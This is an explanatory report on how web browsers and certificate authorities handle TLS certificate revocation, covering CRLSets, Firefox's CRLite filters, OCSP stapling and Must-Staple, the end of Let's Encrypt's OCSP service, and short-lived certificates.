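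Ristić (2024) goes further than Liu and colleagues. In *Apple Wants to Limit Certificates to Forty-Five Days*, he writes that "browsers decided to drop revocation", and rejects the common view that it is simply broken. He thinks this decision left a big security hole for anyone who loses control of a private key. Huston also criticizes Chrome, which warns people about unencrypted sites but ignores most revocations.

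Browser makers chose to accept certificates when the check fails. Chrome had hard-failed for some sites before 2011, and Firefox had a setting that turned hard-fail on for all sites. Chrome's users could also switch on soft-fail checks until May 2014, when, according to GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, the developers removed the option because they thought it confused people. Soft-fail had left visitors exposed even before browsers stopped sending queries, because an attacker near the visitor could block them. The faults that Cloudflare found in 2017 suggest that browser makers had good reason to fear hard-fail.

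Ristić has a stronger case when he complains that browsers did not want to support Must-Staple, a marker that lets a site opt in to hard-fail. Firefox enforced it, but Chrome did not. The objections to hard-fail are much weaker for a site that has chosen it and can collect the CA's answers in advance.

Ristić concludes that once browsers stopped checking for revocation, shorter certificate lifetimes became inevitable. Langley had wanted them since 2011. He wrote that if certificates were valid for only a few days, nobody would care about a six-hour outage at a CA, and a site could "revoke" a certificate by not renewing it.

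## Revocation lists delivered with browser updates

A browser maker can collect revocations from the CAs and send them to every user ahead of time, as it does with other updates. When the user opens a website, the browser checks the certificate against its own copy of the list. It therefore does not have to choose between soft-fail and hard-fail, and no query delays the page or reveals the visit.

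### Blocking an update instead of a query

In April 2011, two employees of the CA AffirmTrust proposed to the CA/Browser Forum that revocation lists be delivered with browser updates. Langley announced Chrome's version on ImperialViolet in February 2012. In the same post, he said that Chrome would stop making most live checks.

An attacker can block an update as easily as a query, but has to do it for much longer. A thief with a stolen key can defeat a live check by blocking the query during the attack, but to defeat a delivered list must block every update from the moment of revocation, because a single successful download protects the visitor. Suppose a CA revokes a stolen certificate on Monday and the thief sets up a fake Wi-Fi access point in a café on Friday. A customer's laptop has probably been online at home and at work since Monday, so the thief would have needed to control those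 networks too, before knowing who would come to the café.

Some visitors remain exposed. A laptop that has been off since Sunday still has the old list when it connects in the café. A state that controls all the connections into a country can also block the browser maker's updates for weeks, at least for people who stay there and have no way around the block. But it would have to block them for everyone it might want to attack later, and people are more likely to notice that than a few missing OCSP answers.

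### DigiNotar and Chrome's CRLSets

Browser makers already sent out revocations in emergencies. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued themselves hundreds of certificates, including one for Google's domains that somebody used against people in Iran. DigiNotar's records did not show everything the attackers had issued, so nobody could compile a complete list of serial numbers to revoke. Browser makers instead released updates that ended all trust in DigiNotar.

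Chrome's users had to restart the browser before such an update took effect. Langley wanted something lighter, and the result was the CRLSet, a list that Chrome downloads through its update system and applies without a restart. CRLSets came too late for DigiNotar, but they were designed for such emergencies. A short list can be very effective then, because blocking one CA certificate blocks every website certificate that depends on it. Eight entries would have been enough in the eMudhra case.

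Google also uses CRLSets for some less urgent revocations. According to the Chromium Projects, the website for Chrome's open-source code, Google's crawler downloads the revocation lists that CAs have disclosed, at most once every few hours, and checks each list's signature. Google then includes a subset of the revocations in the CRLSet. The code that reads a CRLSet is public, but Google has not published the process that selects the entries.

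Mozilla introduced a similar list for Firefox in 2015, called OneCRL, but limited it to CA certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* explains that there are few of these and that CAs seldom revoke them, so a complete list is practical. OneCRL had 357 entries in January 2017. It would have helped protect users from a rogue intermediate CA, but not from someone who had stolen a single website's key.

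### Why Chrome could not pick out the urgent revocations

Langley's plan relied on most revocations being routine, such as those made because a company had changed its name or closed a website. He thought Chrome could leave these out of its list to save space, and he asked CAs to give a reason for each revocation so that Chrome could identify the important ones.

The standard has codes for the reason a certificate was revoked, but CAs did not use them consistently. Mozilla's *Revocation Reason Codes for TLS Server Certificates* (2022) reports that no policy had specified when to use each code. Some CAs gave no reasons, and others gave the same one for every revocation. Mozilla began requiring CAs to use one of five codes in certain situations. For instance, a subscriber must choose "key compromise" if they believe an unauthorised person has had access to the private key.

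The new rules did not solve the problem. In August 2025, Mozilla found that about half of all revocations still had no reason code, and suspected that some subscribers had security problems they did not want to disclose. Software bugs can also make the code wrong. *Let's Encrypt Experience with Upgrading Revocation Reason in CRLs* (Christofferson, 2025) describes a bug in one part of Let's Encrypt's revocation list. If a subscriber revoked a certificate and later reported that its key had leaked, that part of the list kept showing the original reason.

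Even an accurate reason code may not show how dangerous a certificate is. Under Mozilla's rules, a subscriber who has sold a domain should choose "cessation of operation", which sounds routine. But the seller still has a working key for a website that now belongs to someone else, as in the cases that Ma and colleagues counted. A browser that blocks only certificates revoked for key compromise would accept the seller's certificate.

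According to a July 2024 email to Chromium's developers, which Schanck quotes, Chrome had begun to include revocations for key compromise in its CRLSets and should now block the affected certificates within 24 to 48 hours. That October, Schanck counted 28,669 certificates in a CRLSet and 28,575 revocations for key compromise on the CAs' own lists. The similar totals suggest that these revocations made up most of the CRLSet, but he does not say how many appeared in both.

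In August 2025, Mozilla found that CRLSets contained about 35,000 of the web's four million revocations, or just under 1 per cent, in a 600 kB file. Liu and colleagues had found a share of 0.35 per cent in 2015. If the reason codes were reliable, the included revocations might be the ones that matter most.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) outlines a new certificate system for Chrome, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, that CAs could begin joining in the third quarter of 2027. Chrome's existing system will continue alongside it. In the new system, Google may replace today's revocation lists and require CAs to report only compromised keys. If it does, the new system will rely on expiry alone to deal with certificates still held by former domain owners.

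### Edge and Safari

Microsoft's Edge, which is built on Chrome's code, also uses CRLSets, according to *How Do Browsers Handle Revoked SSL/TLS Certificates?*, an article by the CA SSL.com. Apple compiles its own list for Safari. If a certificate is on that list, Safari sends an OCSP query to confirm the revocation, according to the article, which relies on a 2017 talk by Apple.

If Safari still works this way, it cannot confirm a revocation by a CA that has stopped answering OCSP queries. This may explain a problem a developer reported on Apple's support forum in *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*. After Let's Encrypt ended its OCSP service, Safari opened a test site with a revoked Let's Encrypt certificate, while Chrome and Firefox usually blocked it. Apple's engineer declined to go into the cause and advised the developer to file a bug report.

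### A filter for every revocation

A browser that has all the revocations does not need to guess which ones matter, but the size of the full list was an obstacle to delivering it. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues (2017) counted 12.7 million revoked certificates that had not yet expired, and calculated that a CRLSet containing all of them would take up 166 MB. They proposed a much smaller format, CRLite, in *A Scalable System for Pushing All TLS Revocations to All Browsers*.

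CRLite builds on the Bloom filter, a compact way of recording which items belong to a set. The filter is a row of bits that are all 0 at first. To add a certificate, a program puts its details through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a certificate, the browser calculates its positions in the same way and checks the bits there. If any of them is 0, the certificate is not in the set. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but other certificates may have set the same bits by chance.

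On its own, a Bloom filter of revoked certificates would sometimes cause the browser to block a website whose certificate has not been revoked. Preventing this requires knowing every certificate in advance, which Certificate Transparency logs have made possible. The program that builds the filter can test all the unrevoked certificates against it and find the ones that match by mistake. It puts these in a second filter, which will wrongly match some of the revoked certificates, so it puts those in a third, and so on until no mistakes are left.

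Take a million certificates, of which 10,000 are revoked. With the error rates that Larisch and colleagues recommend, the first four filters would look roughly like this:

| Filter | Certificates added | Certificates that match by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 revoked | 7,100 unrevoked |
| 2 | 7,100 unrevoked | 5,000 revoked |
| 3 | 5,000 revoked | 3,500 unrevoked |
| 4 | 3,500 unrevoked | 2,500 revoked |

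The browser tries the filters in order and stops at the first one that the certificate does not match. The certificate is revoked if that filter's number is even and not revoked if it is odd. For example, a certificate that matches filter 1 but not filter 2 is revoked, because filter 2 contains every unrevoked certificate that matched filter 1. Most unrevoked certificates do not match filter 1, so the browser can usually stop there.

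Larisch and colleagues estimated that users would download 10 MB at first and then 580 kB a day. They argued that browsers could then hard-fail, because a missing answer from a CA would no longer matter.

Putting this into practice took eight years. Ristić (2025) recalls in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* that nobody could find all the revocation lists before Certificate Transparency became widely used in 2018. Some CAs, including Let's Encrypt, published website revocations only through OCSP until browser makers required lists. Mozilla began to build CRLite soon after the 2017 proposal, but the web kept growing. By mid-2024, the full set of filters was about 18 MB and the updates about 800 kB a day. Mozilla issued a new set roughly every ten days, so each user would have downloaded about 26 MB per cycle. Mozilla considered this too much to turn CRLite on for everyone.

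### How small the list can be

There is a mathematical limit to how far such data can be compressed. Suppose that r of n certificates are revoked. Each possible choice of r certificates needs its own encoding, and k bits can distinguish only 2ᵏ choices. The minimum is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose r certificates from n. If r is much smaller than n, this is approximately

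r log₂(n/r) + 1.44r bits.

For the million certificates with 10,000 revoked, the minimum size is about 10.1 kB. The 2017 design would need about 17 kB by the formula in its paper, partly because a Bloom filter takes 44 per cent more space than the theoretical minimum for its error rate.

In 2022, the cryptographer Mike Hamburg showed how to get closer to the limit with only two levels. Schanck built on this to create the Clubcard, the format Firefox now uses. Its first level is a table of bits, and a hash function assigns each certificate a set of positions in the table. The program solves a system of equations to choose the bits so that, for each revoked certificate, the bits at its positions add up to an even number. An unrevoked certificate has a one in two chance of passing this test. With six tests, the chance of passing them all falls to one in 64, so about 15,500 of the 990,000 unrevoked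 certificates pass.

The second level covers only the 25,500 certificates that pass the first, 10,000 of them revoked. It uses another table, in which the bits for each revoked certificate add up to an even number and the bits for each of the others add up to an odd number. The browser treats a certificate as revoked only if it passes both levels. The first level takes about six bits for each revoked certificate and the second about one bit for each certificate that reaches it, for a total of about 10.7 kB. In a simulation with these numbers, Schanck measured 11.1 kB, which is 10 per cent above the minimum.

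For the real web, however, Clubcards are smaller than the formula seems to allow. In November 2024, there were about 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones. The formula gives 8 million × (6.81 + 1.44) bits, or about 8.3 MB, but Schanck's Clubcard took up 6.7 MB.

This is possible because the formula assumes that every certificate is equally likely to be revoked, but some CAs revoke far more of their certificates than others. A Clubcard divides the certificates by issuer and encodes each group separately.

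A small example shows how this saves space. Two issuers have 1,000 certificates each, and one has revoked 100 of them while the other has revoked none. A more exact version of the formula gives the minimum as about n × H(r/n) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

- Together, the issuers have 2,000 certificates with 5 per cent revoked. H(0.05) is about 0.286, so the minimum is about 573 bits.
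- Separately, the first issuer has 1,000 certificates with 10 per cent revoked. H(0.1) is about 0.469, so it needs about 469 bits. The second issuer needs none.

The combined encoding wastes about 100 bits ruling out revocations by an issuer that has made none. The separate encoding needs a few extra bits to record how many certificates each issuer has revoked, but this matters little when issuers have millions of certificates. Schanck calculated that also dividing the certificates by expiry time could reduce the size by up to another 17 per cent, though the extra bookkeeping would offset some of the saving.

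A 6.7 MB Clubcard uses less than 7 bits per revoked certificate, compared with about 137 bits in the CRLSet that Mozilla measured. A list for AI chips would be even smaller, because there are far fewer AI chips than website certificates.

### CRLite in Firefox

Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, released in April 2025. Firefox downloads a full list of about 4 MB every 45 days and updates it every 12 hours, which averages 300 kB a day. That is half the size of a daily CRLSet, though CRLite covers more than a hundred times as many revocations. Downloading the CAs' own lists every day would take a thousand times as much data as CRLite.

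In Firefox 142, Mozilla turned off OCSP queries for domain-validated certificates, the common type for which the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain. This is probably why Mozilla's *Firefox Security and Privacy newsletter* (2025) lists 142 as the first desktop version with CRLite. It also announces CRLite for Android from Firefox 145. According to Schanck's *Enable CRLite on mobile*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker, Android phones download their CRLite data from a separate "priority" channel. The name suggests that this channel carries only some revocations, so the claim that Firefox has all revocations may apply only to computers.

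As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80 per cent, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Other changes to Firefox or to websites could have contributed, but connections were also faster on average with CRLite on in Schanck's earlier experiment. Browser makers had long cited speed as a reason not to check for revocation, but in Firefox CRLite was both faster and more thorough than the previous method.

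A disaster like Heartbleed could still make the list grow. Schanck imagines a CA with 180 million valid certificates, of which 0.1 per cent are revoked, adding about 0.29 MB to the Clubcard. If the CA then discovers a fault and revokes all 14 million certificates from one week, its share grows to 10.6 MB, more than the entire Clubcard took up before. Also dividing the certificates by expiry time would reduce this to 0.27 MB, because a group in which every certificate is revoked needs almost no space. With the same division, the CA's share would be 2.24 MB if it revoked a random half of that week's certificates. In 2025, Mozilla was working on better ways to divide the certificates.

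### What CRLite misses

CRLite works only for certificates included in the data used to build its filter. For any other certificate, the filter might return either result by chance. Firefox therefore first checks when the certificate entered the public logs, and ignores the filter if that date is too recent. In tests with Firefox's preview version, CRLite could determine whether the certificate had been revoked in 93 per cent of checks. In another 5 per cent the filter did not cover the certificate, and in 2 per cent the user had not downloaded any filter.

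Schanck thinks most of the uncovered certificates are new. A log may take up to 24 hours to publish a certificate it has accepted, so the filter excludes roughly the last day's certificates. Other uncovered certificates probably come from companies' private CAs, which do not use the public logs.

The gap for new certificates is worse than its size suggests, because an attacker who tricks a CA into issuing a certificate can use it immediately, and Schanck notes that certificates are most likely to be revoked soon after they are issued. Firefox could previously query the CA in such cases, but since version 142 it no longer does so for domain-validated certificates. Mozilla plans to use a log format that numbers its entries, which would let the filter cover new certificates sooner.

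This delay may have affected Huston's trial for APNIC, because his certificate was only a few hours old when he revoked it. But a 24-hour exclusion and a 12-hour wait for the next update add up to only a day and a half, and Firefox still accepted the certificate two days later. Huston did not establish the cause.

CRLite also depends on Mozilla collecting every list correctly. In June 2025, a user called hanno noticed that Firefox still opened a Kenyan government website two days after the CA had revoked the site's certificate for key compromise. According to *Revoked certificates not added to CRLite*, a bug had stopped Mozilla's program from reading the lists of one CA, emSign, which is eMudhra's certificate brand. After the bug was fixed, the program read 24 of emSign's lists for the first time.

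Anyone could have found this failure in Mozilla's public logs, but apparently nobody had. Schanck warned in the same discussion that a malicious CA could give Mozilla a different list from the one it showed everyone else, which would be much harder to detect. Mozilla's long-term solution is for outside parties to audit the filters. Larisch and colleagues had included such audits in their design, and criticised CRLSets and OneCRL because users had to trust the browser maker and could not check its work.

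### Programs other than browsers

Many programs other than browsers rely on certificates, including software updaters, command-line tools and server programs that exchange data with each other. Ochtman writes in *Upki* that such programs do not check for revocation at all on Linux, whereas Windows and macOS provide a system service for it. That service only helps programs that use it, and Tsai found in the eMudhra case that some command-line tools on macOS do not.

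Ochtman's project, upki, aims to give Linux programs the same data that Firefox uses. Canonical, which develops Ubuntu Linux, funds the project and runs a server that distributes the filters. *Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* set out a plan to offer upki as an option in Ubuntu 26.04 and install it by default in 26.10. In July 2026, *upki preview for ubuntu* (2026) still described upki as experimental, but upki could already work with OpenSSL, which many Linux programs use.

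Mozilla has made its code free for others to use, and says in *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* that it hopes other browsers will adopt CRLite. Google's plans, however, suggest that Chrome will use a shorter list.

### Whether revocation can work

Langley's arguments that revocation doesn't work were about live checks, and they still hold for those. He never thought they applied equally to delivered lists, which he introduced to Chrome himself. A complete list used to be impractical because of its size and the difficulty of finding every revocation, but Mozilla has largely overcome both problems. Huston's 2026 verdict that "revocation is a failure" is therefore too sweeping. It describes what most people on the web experience, because they use Chrome or Safari. But technical limits no longer force Chrome's coverage to be low, and Google now chooses to keep it that way.

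CRLite succeeded under favourable conditions. Public logs list nearly all the certificates, browser makers can compel CAs to disclose their revocations, and Mozilla connects to its users' browsers every day. Most of those users have no reason to avoid the updates. Schanck mentions that some people turn off the service that delivers them, and Firefox continues to work without it. This does little harm on the web, because the person who turns off the protection is the one who loses it. Being able to turn off the updates would be a serious weakness if the person controlling the device wanted to keep using a revoked credential.

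Revocation through a delivered list also takes time. After somebody reports a stolen key, the CA may take up to 24 hours to revoke the certificate. Mozilla's program then has to collect the new list, and Firefox may not download the next update for another 12 hours. Even if all goes well, the thief can have about a day and a half to use the key. This is a great improvement if the certificate has 200 days left, but a much smaller one if it expires within the week.

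## OCSP stapling and the closing of OCSP

Delivered lists put browser makers in charge of revocation checks. An older remedy, OCSP stapling, relied on websites to send browsers the CA's answer on whether a certificate had been revoked. *The Slow Death of OCSP* (Ristić, 2025) dates the stapling standard to April 2006, almost six years before Langley announced CRLSets.

### How stapling works

1. The web server reads the OCSP address in its own certificate and sends the CA a query about that certificate.
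2. The CA returns its usual signed answer, and the server stores it.
3. A visitor's browser opens a connection and asks for a stapled answer.
4. The server sends its certificate, the intermediate's certificate and the stored answer.
5. The browser checks the answer's signature, serial number and dates, exactly as if the answer had come straight from the CA.
6. The server collects a new answer before the old one expires.

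The browser does not have to trust the server, because the server cannot forge the CA's signature.

Stapling fixed much of what was wrong with live checks. Only the server contacts the CA, so the CA does not learn who is visiting the site. The browser makes no extra connection, so the page does not have to wait for one. The CA also has far fewer queries to answer. If 700,000 people open a site in one week and none of their browsers has a stored answer, the CA may receive 700,000 queries about the same certificate without stapling, compared with seven from a server that staples and collects a new answer every day.

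The stapled response covers only the site's own certificate, not the intermediates. A later extension lets a server send several responses at once, but *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, Lok and colleagues, 2018) reported that it was not yet widely adopted.

A thief with a stolen key is a much bigger problem, because the thief runs their own server and decides what it sends. After the CA has revoked the certificate and the last "good" answer has expired, the thief can leave out the staple. The browser cannot treat a missing staple as suspicious, since many honest sites do not staple either. If the browser then queries the CA itself, the thief can block the query and rely on soft-fail. The security researcher Scott Helme recommends stapling but concedes that "it only removes the negatives" of OCSP.

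### Must-Staple

Must-Staple, which became a standard in October 2015, closes this gap. It is a marker that the CA puts in a certificate at the subscriber's request. Browsers are supposed to reject a certificate with this marker unless a valid staple comes with it. The CA's signature covers the marker, so a thief cannot remove it.

In the earlier example, the thief saved a "good" answer that was valid until noon on 8 June. If the certificate has the marker, the thief can staple this answer until then, but afterwards a compliant browser will refuse the connection. Without the marker, the thief could keep using the certificate until it expired, perhaps months later.

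In return, the site risks hard-fail. If its server cannot get a new answer before the old one expires, compliant browsers will reject the real site too. The site needs a new signature from the CA every week or so, much as it would with a one-week certificate. Helme recalls that few operators wanted their site's availability to depend on a server they did not control.

Must-Staple also applies only to certificates that carry the marker. An attacker who tricks a CA into issuing a new certificate for the same site can ask for one without it.

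### Why few sites used it

Chung and colleagues tested whether CAs, browsers and web servers were ready for Must-Staple. They first counted the certificates with the marker and found 29,709 in an April 2018 snapshot of 112.8 million valid certificates, or about one in 3,800. Let's Encrypt had issued 97 per cent of these. The million most popular sites had only 100 between them.

To test the CAs, the researchers picked up to 50 certificates for each of 536 OCSP servers. They queried the status of every certificate once an hour for more than four months, from Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul. At least one server failed to respond in every hour of the test. The average failure rate ranged from 2.2 per cent of queries in Virginia to 5.7 per cent in São Paulo, and more than a third of the servers had at least one outage. Most outages lasted a few hours. A two-hour outage at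 the CA Comodo affected about 163,000 of the most popular sites, though only from three of the six locations. Other faults lasted far longer. The test machine in São Paulo could not get the status of a certificate belonging to the bank Wells Fargo until the end of August.

Some servers responded but sent nothing useful, such as an empty message or the single character "0". Others sent answers that were correctly signed but dangerous. Eleven servers issued answers valid for more than a month, in one case for 1,251 days, which would give a thief almost three and a half years to use a stolen key. Five servers answered "good" for at least one certificate that the same CA had listed as revoked. Two of the CAs explained that they kept separate databases for OCSP and their revocation lists.

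Even so, Chung and colleagues did not think the CAs' servers would prevent wide use of Must-Staple. A typical OCSP response was valid for a week, so a website that fetched a new one well before the old one expired could keep working through an outage of a few hours.

Browsers did much worse. The researchers set up a site with a Must-Staple certificate and turned stapling off, so that any browser that enforced the marker would refuse to connect. They tested 16 combinations of browser and operating system. All 16 requested a staple, but only Firefox on Windows, macOS, Linux and Android rejected the certificate when none came. The other 12 accepted it without querying the CA.

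Finally, they tested Apache and Nginx, two of the most popular web-server programs. Neither stapled unless an administrator turned the feature on, and both had faults when it was on.

| Situation | Apache 2.4.18 | Nginx 1.13.12 |
|---|---|---|
| The first visitor arrives and the server has no stored answer | Makes the visitor wait while it fetches one | Sends no staple |
| The stored answer has expired | Keeps sending it | Fetches a new one |
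| The CA's server fails while the stored answer is still valid | Discards the stored answer | Keeps sending it |

Apache's last fault undermines the reassuring result about CAs. A two-hour outage is harmless only if the web server keeps the answer it already has, and Apache threw that answer away. Firefox could then reject a site whose server had just held an answer valid for several more days. With Nginx, Firefox could reject the site for the first visitor. Somebody had reported this fault to Nginx's developers more than three years earlier. Ristić notes that Microsoft's web server always stapled reliably, as did a newer program called Caddy.

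Chrome's developers also thought the web was not ready. In *Feature request*, a discussion on a Chromium mailing list, one of them wrote that Must-Staple was not fundamentally flawed, but that their experience and data from users were reasons not to add it yet. The person who requested the feature replied that the site's operator should judge the risk, and asked whether the data were public.

This was another deadlock, like the one Liu and colleagues had described. As long as only Firefox enforced the marker, a site that used it risked an outage to protect a minority of its visitors. Few sites therefore asked for it, so the developers of web servers had little reason to fix stapling. Chung and colleagues thought that a handful of large organisations could break the deadlock, but doubted that browser makers would go first. Years later, *Modest Proposal for Preserving OCSP* offered a similar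 test site where people could try their own browsers, and warned that the results "aren't great".

### The vote to make OCSP optional

The CA/Browser Forum's rules required CAs to run OCSP servers even after Chrome had stopped querying them. Dickson and Clements proposed what became ballot SC-063, which ended this requirement. Besides the privacy problem, they cited the many routine incidents at OCSP servers and the disproportionate cost of running them reliably for the whole web. *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) records that 28 CAs voted for it in July 2023 and only one, Certinomis, voted against. Google, Mozilla and Apple also voted for it.

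Since March 2024, CAs have been free to drop OCSP, but they must publish CRLs. A CA may split its list as long as the parts together contain every revocation. Browser makers can therefore compile their own lists from complete data.

The ballot also exempted short-lived certificates, which need not contain the address of a CRL or an OCSP server and which the CA does not have to revoke. These certificates could at first be valid for up to ten days, and since 15 March 2026 the limit has been seven. The ten-day limit matched the longest validity the rules allowed for CRLs and OCSP answers. An attacker with an old answer could already use a revoked certificate for up to ten days, so a ten-day certificate that nobody could revoke was no more dangerous.

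CAs also have to satisfy the makers of root stores, and Microsoft still required an OCSP address in every website certificate. In a presentation to the Forum, Microsoft attributed this to "platform constraints", without elaborating. It changed its position in the autumn of 2024, when Sokol (2024), in *Microsoft Face to Face Presentation*, told CAs that they would probably be able to choose either OCSP or CRLs from 1 November. The CRL for a certificate with no OCSP address should stay below 10 MB, so that it could still protect users after a mass revocation.

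### Let's Encrypt turns off its servers

Let's Encrypt announced in July 2024 that it would close its OCSP service as soon as possible, and that it would set a timetable once Microsoft made OCSP optional (Aas, 2024, *Intent to End OCSP Service*). It published the timetable that December in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*.

- On 30 January 2025, Let's Encrypt began refusing requests for Must-Staple certificates from most accounts. According to Let's Encrypt's *Support for OCSP Must-Staple Now Disabled*, accounts that had requested one after 18 October 2024 had until 7 May to change their settings.
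- On 7 May, it stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates and refused all requests for Must-Staple.
- On 6 August, it turned off its OCSP servers.

Let's Encrypt's certificates were valid for 90 days, and the last two dates are 91 days apart, so every certificate that contained the servers' address had expired by the time the servers shut down.

In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas gives privacy as the main reason for the closure. Let's Encrypt deliberately kept no record of which internet addresses had asked about which sites. But a CA could keep such a record by accident or because the law required it.

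His second reason is that a CA with fewer systems to run can more easily keep them reliable and follow the rules, and OCSP took considerable resources every year. At the peak in early 2025, Let's Encrypt received about 340 billion OCSP queries a month. Akamai, which donated its CDN's services for ten years, answered most of them from stored copies, but about 15,000 a second still reached Let's Encrypt's own servers.

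Ristić puts more weight on the cost. He argues that OCSP, as browsers used it, made nobody more secure, so Let's Encrypt was spending money for nothing. His point also strengthens the privacy argument, since it is hard to justify revealing which sites people visit for a check that does not protect them.

In *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, a user called patch-work objects that Let's Encrypt did not collect the data, and that its refusal to do so was an advantage over other CAs. Patch-work had also set up stapling correctly, so visitors' browsers did not need to contact the CA. But every program that receives a certificate can see the OCSP address in it, so Let's Encrypt could not run a public OCSP service for sites that stapled correctly without also receiving queries from other sites' visitors.

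### What replaced OCSP

CRLs, which Let's Encrypt had published since 2022, directly replaced OCSP. Unlike in the old method, browser makers now process the CAs' lists centrally.

Ristić describes the change differently, as sidestepping revocation by using short-lived certificates. Shorter lifetimes were a parallel measure encouraged by the same ballot, but Let's Encrypt named CRLs as the substitute for OCSP in both its first and last announcements. Short-lived certificates were still rare ten months after the shutdown. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026 The State of Crypto*, found that only 0.3 per cent of about 658,000 certificates on popular sites had a lifetime of 47 days or less, while 77 per cent had one between 48 and 90 days. Helme considers revocation a much smaller problem at 90 days than it used to be, but a thief may still be able to use a stolen key for nearly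 three months.

### What broke outside browsers

Aas expected little disruption because most OCSP software "fails open", another term for soft-fail. This behavior made OCSP nearly useless against attackers, but it also made OCSP fairly safe to turn off. Helme pointed out, however, that a program that tolerates an unresponsive server might still break if the certificate contains no OCSP address. Certificates had fairly reliably included one for over a decade.

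The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had this problem. It had stapled for years, mainly because Firefox would otherwise have queried the CA and revealed readers' visits. Wikimedia's *Research and respond to Let's Encrypt's intent to deprecate OCSP*, a record of the engineers' work, includes an early prediction that the first certificate without an address would break the system that fetched and stored answers. On 15 May 2025, eight days after Let's Encrypt dropped the addresses, an engineer reported problems in live services and set the priority to "Unbreak Now!" The team started removing stapling and the software that monitored it, and lowered the priority 36 minutes later.

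Nginx coped better. If a certificate has no OCSP address, Nginx prints a warning and carries on without stapling, according to *Nginx test reports warning*, a support article from the web-hosting software maker Plesk. Administrators on Plesk's forum were still worried. In *Potential issue with OCSP stapling*, one feared that a web server might fail to restart while waiting for an answer from an OCSP server that no longer existed. The same person blamed a missing OCSP answer when some users couldn't install operating system updates.

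Let's Encrypt rejected automatic renewals from operators who had adopted Must-Staple until they removed the marker from their requests. Patch-work complained that it had to dismantle a system that worked and followed the standards. Some hosting companies stopped stapling altogether. WordPress VIP's *Ending OCSP stapling support* (2025) announced that on 27 June 2025 the company would stop sending staples and start refusing certificates with the marker.

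Patch-work also objected to replacing OCSP with CRLs, warning that each browser would have to download up to 8 GB of data from Let's Encrypt alone. CRLite avoids this problem with far smaller downloads. Patch-work's stronger objection is that email and many other services also use certificates, and their programs would have to manage the lists themselves. Projects such as upki may eventually help, but Let's Encrypt turned off OCSP before most of these programs had a good alternative.

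Church (2025) draws on experience with government certificate systems in *The Death of OCSP* to argue that the closure makes it harder to respond when a key is stolen and its certificate must be revoked immediately. This is a loss for programs that queried OCSP and rejected certificates when they got no answer. But the answers these programs relied on could be several days old, and programs that soft-failed lost little.

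### Who still runs OCSP

Many CAs still run OCSP. Helme found that 210,377 popular sites were stapling in June 2026. None of these sites can have been using a current Let's Encrypt certificate, because Let's Encrypt no longer signs OCSP responses. Let's Encrypt issued about 46 per cent of the certificates Helme counted, so roughly six in ten sites with certificates from other CAs were still stapling.

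*Public Sector TLS Trends, Week of 2026-05-17* (Church, 2026) is a much smaller survey, covering 104 sites of US government bodies, the military and defence contractors. Of these sites, 66 had certificates containing an OCSP address. Let's Encrypt was the only CA in the sample that had switched to omitting the address by default.

Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, has delayed its plan to drop OCSP addresses from most of its certificates. *April 2025* (2025), a notice to users, scheduled the change for the second half of the year. One reason for the change was that signing OCSP answers uses capacity that a CA needs to replace certificates quickly after a mass revocation. Some users asked for more time, and Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025) postponed the change to 1 May 2026.

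It is unclear how much changed on that date. In mid-May, Church saw a site gain an OCSP address when it switched from Let's Encrypt to Google Trust Services. On 4 December 2026, the status page of Google Trust Services (2026) still listed OCSP as a service. The plan never covered every certificate, so the servers may be running for the certificates it left out. They can still fail, as they did for 82 minutes on 15 April, according to Google Trust Services' *Incident affecting OCSP* (2026).

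The Greek CA HARICA stopped including OCSP addresses in new certificates by default on 2 March 2026, but expects to keep its OCSP servers running until about May 2027 (HARICA 2026). It has to wait much longer than Let's Encrypt did because some of its older certificates are valid for more than a year. It allows exceptions for customers who need OCSP. HARICA warns that some older systems will reject a certificate without an OCSP address, and advises customers to check any systems that use mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection present certificates.

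DigiCert, one of the largest commercial CAs, has announced no such change. It said in June that its OCSP service would continue as before while it split its CRLs into parts of at most about 9.5 MB, just under Microsoft's limit (DigiCert, 2026).

Microsoft also runs a CA, and its experience shows why others want to stop running OCSP. In November 2025, Microsoft PKI Services discovered that its new OCSP servers were writing times with fractions of a second, which the standard does not allow, so some programs refused to connect. Microsoft moved the traffic back to its old servers, even though it knew they did not meet all current security requirements.

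OCSP is also losing a minor use. A site can use a stapled OCSP response to deliver proof that its certificate is in the public Certificate Transparency logs. *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026) announced that Chrome would stop counting proofs delivered this way in May 2026, because fewer than one in ten million connections relied on them.

Ristić thinks OCSP may survive in private systems where one party controls both sides of the connection. That party can keep the status server running, require a new answer every time, and make its own programs reject any certificate that comes without one.

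## Short-lived certificates

A program that requires a recent status response from the CA with every certificate could require a recently issued certificate instead. The CA has to sign something every few days either way, and a new certificate needs no separate proof that it hasn't been revoked.

### Rivest's proposal

The idea goes back to the 1990s. In 1998 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* that whoever accepts a certificate should decide how recent it must be, because that party suffers if the certificate is wrong. His example is an electronic badge-checker on the door of a sensitive room. It may need evidence from the past day that a visitor still works for the company, which the CA's weekly revocation list cannot provide.

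Rivest also thought the certificate's holder should collect the evidence. If the door accepts only certificates issued today, the employee has to ask the CA for one, and somebody who lost their job yesterday will not get it. The door does not have to download lists or send queries.

He suggested giving each certificate three phases. The CA would guarantee it until one date, expect it to remain good until a later date, and treat it as expired after that. A careful relying party could insist on a certificate in its guaranteed phase, while a party with little at stake could accept an older certificate.

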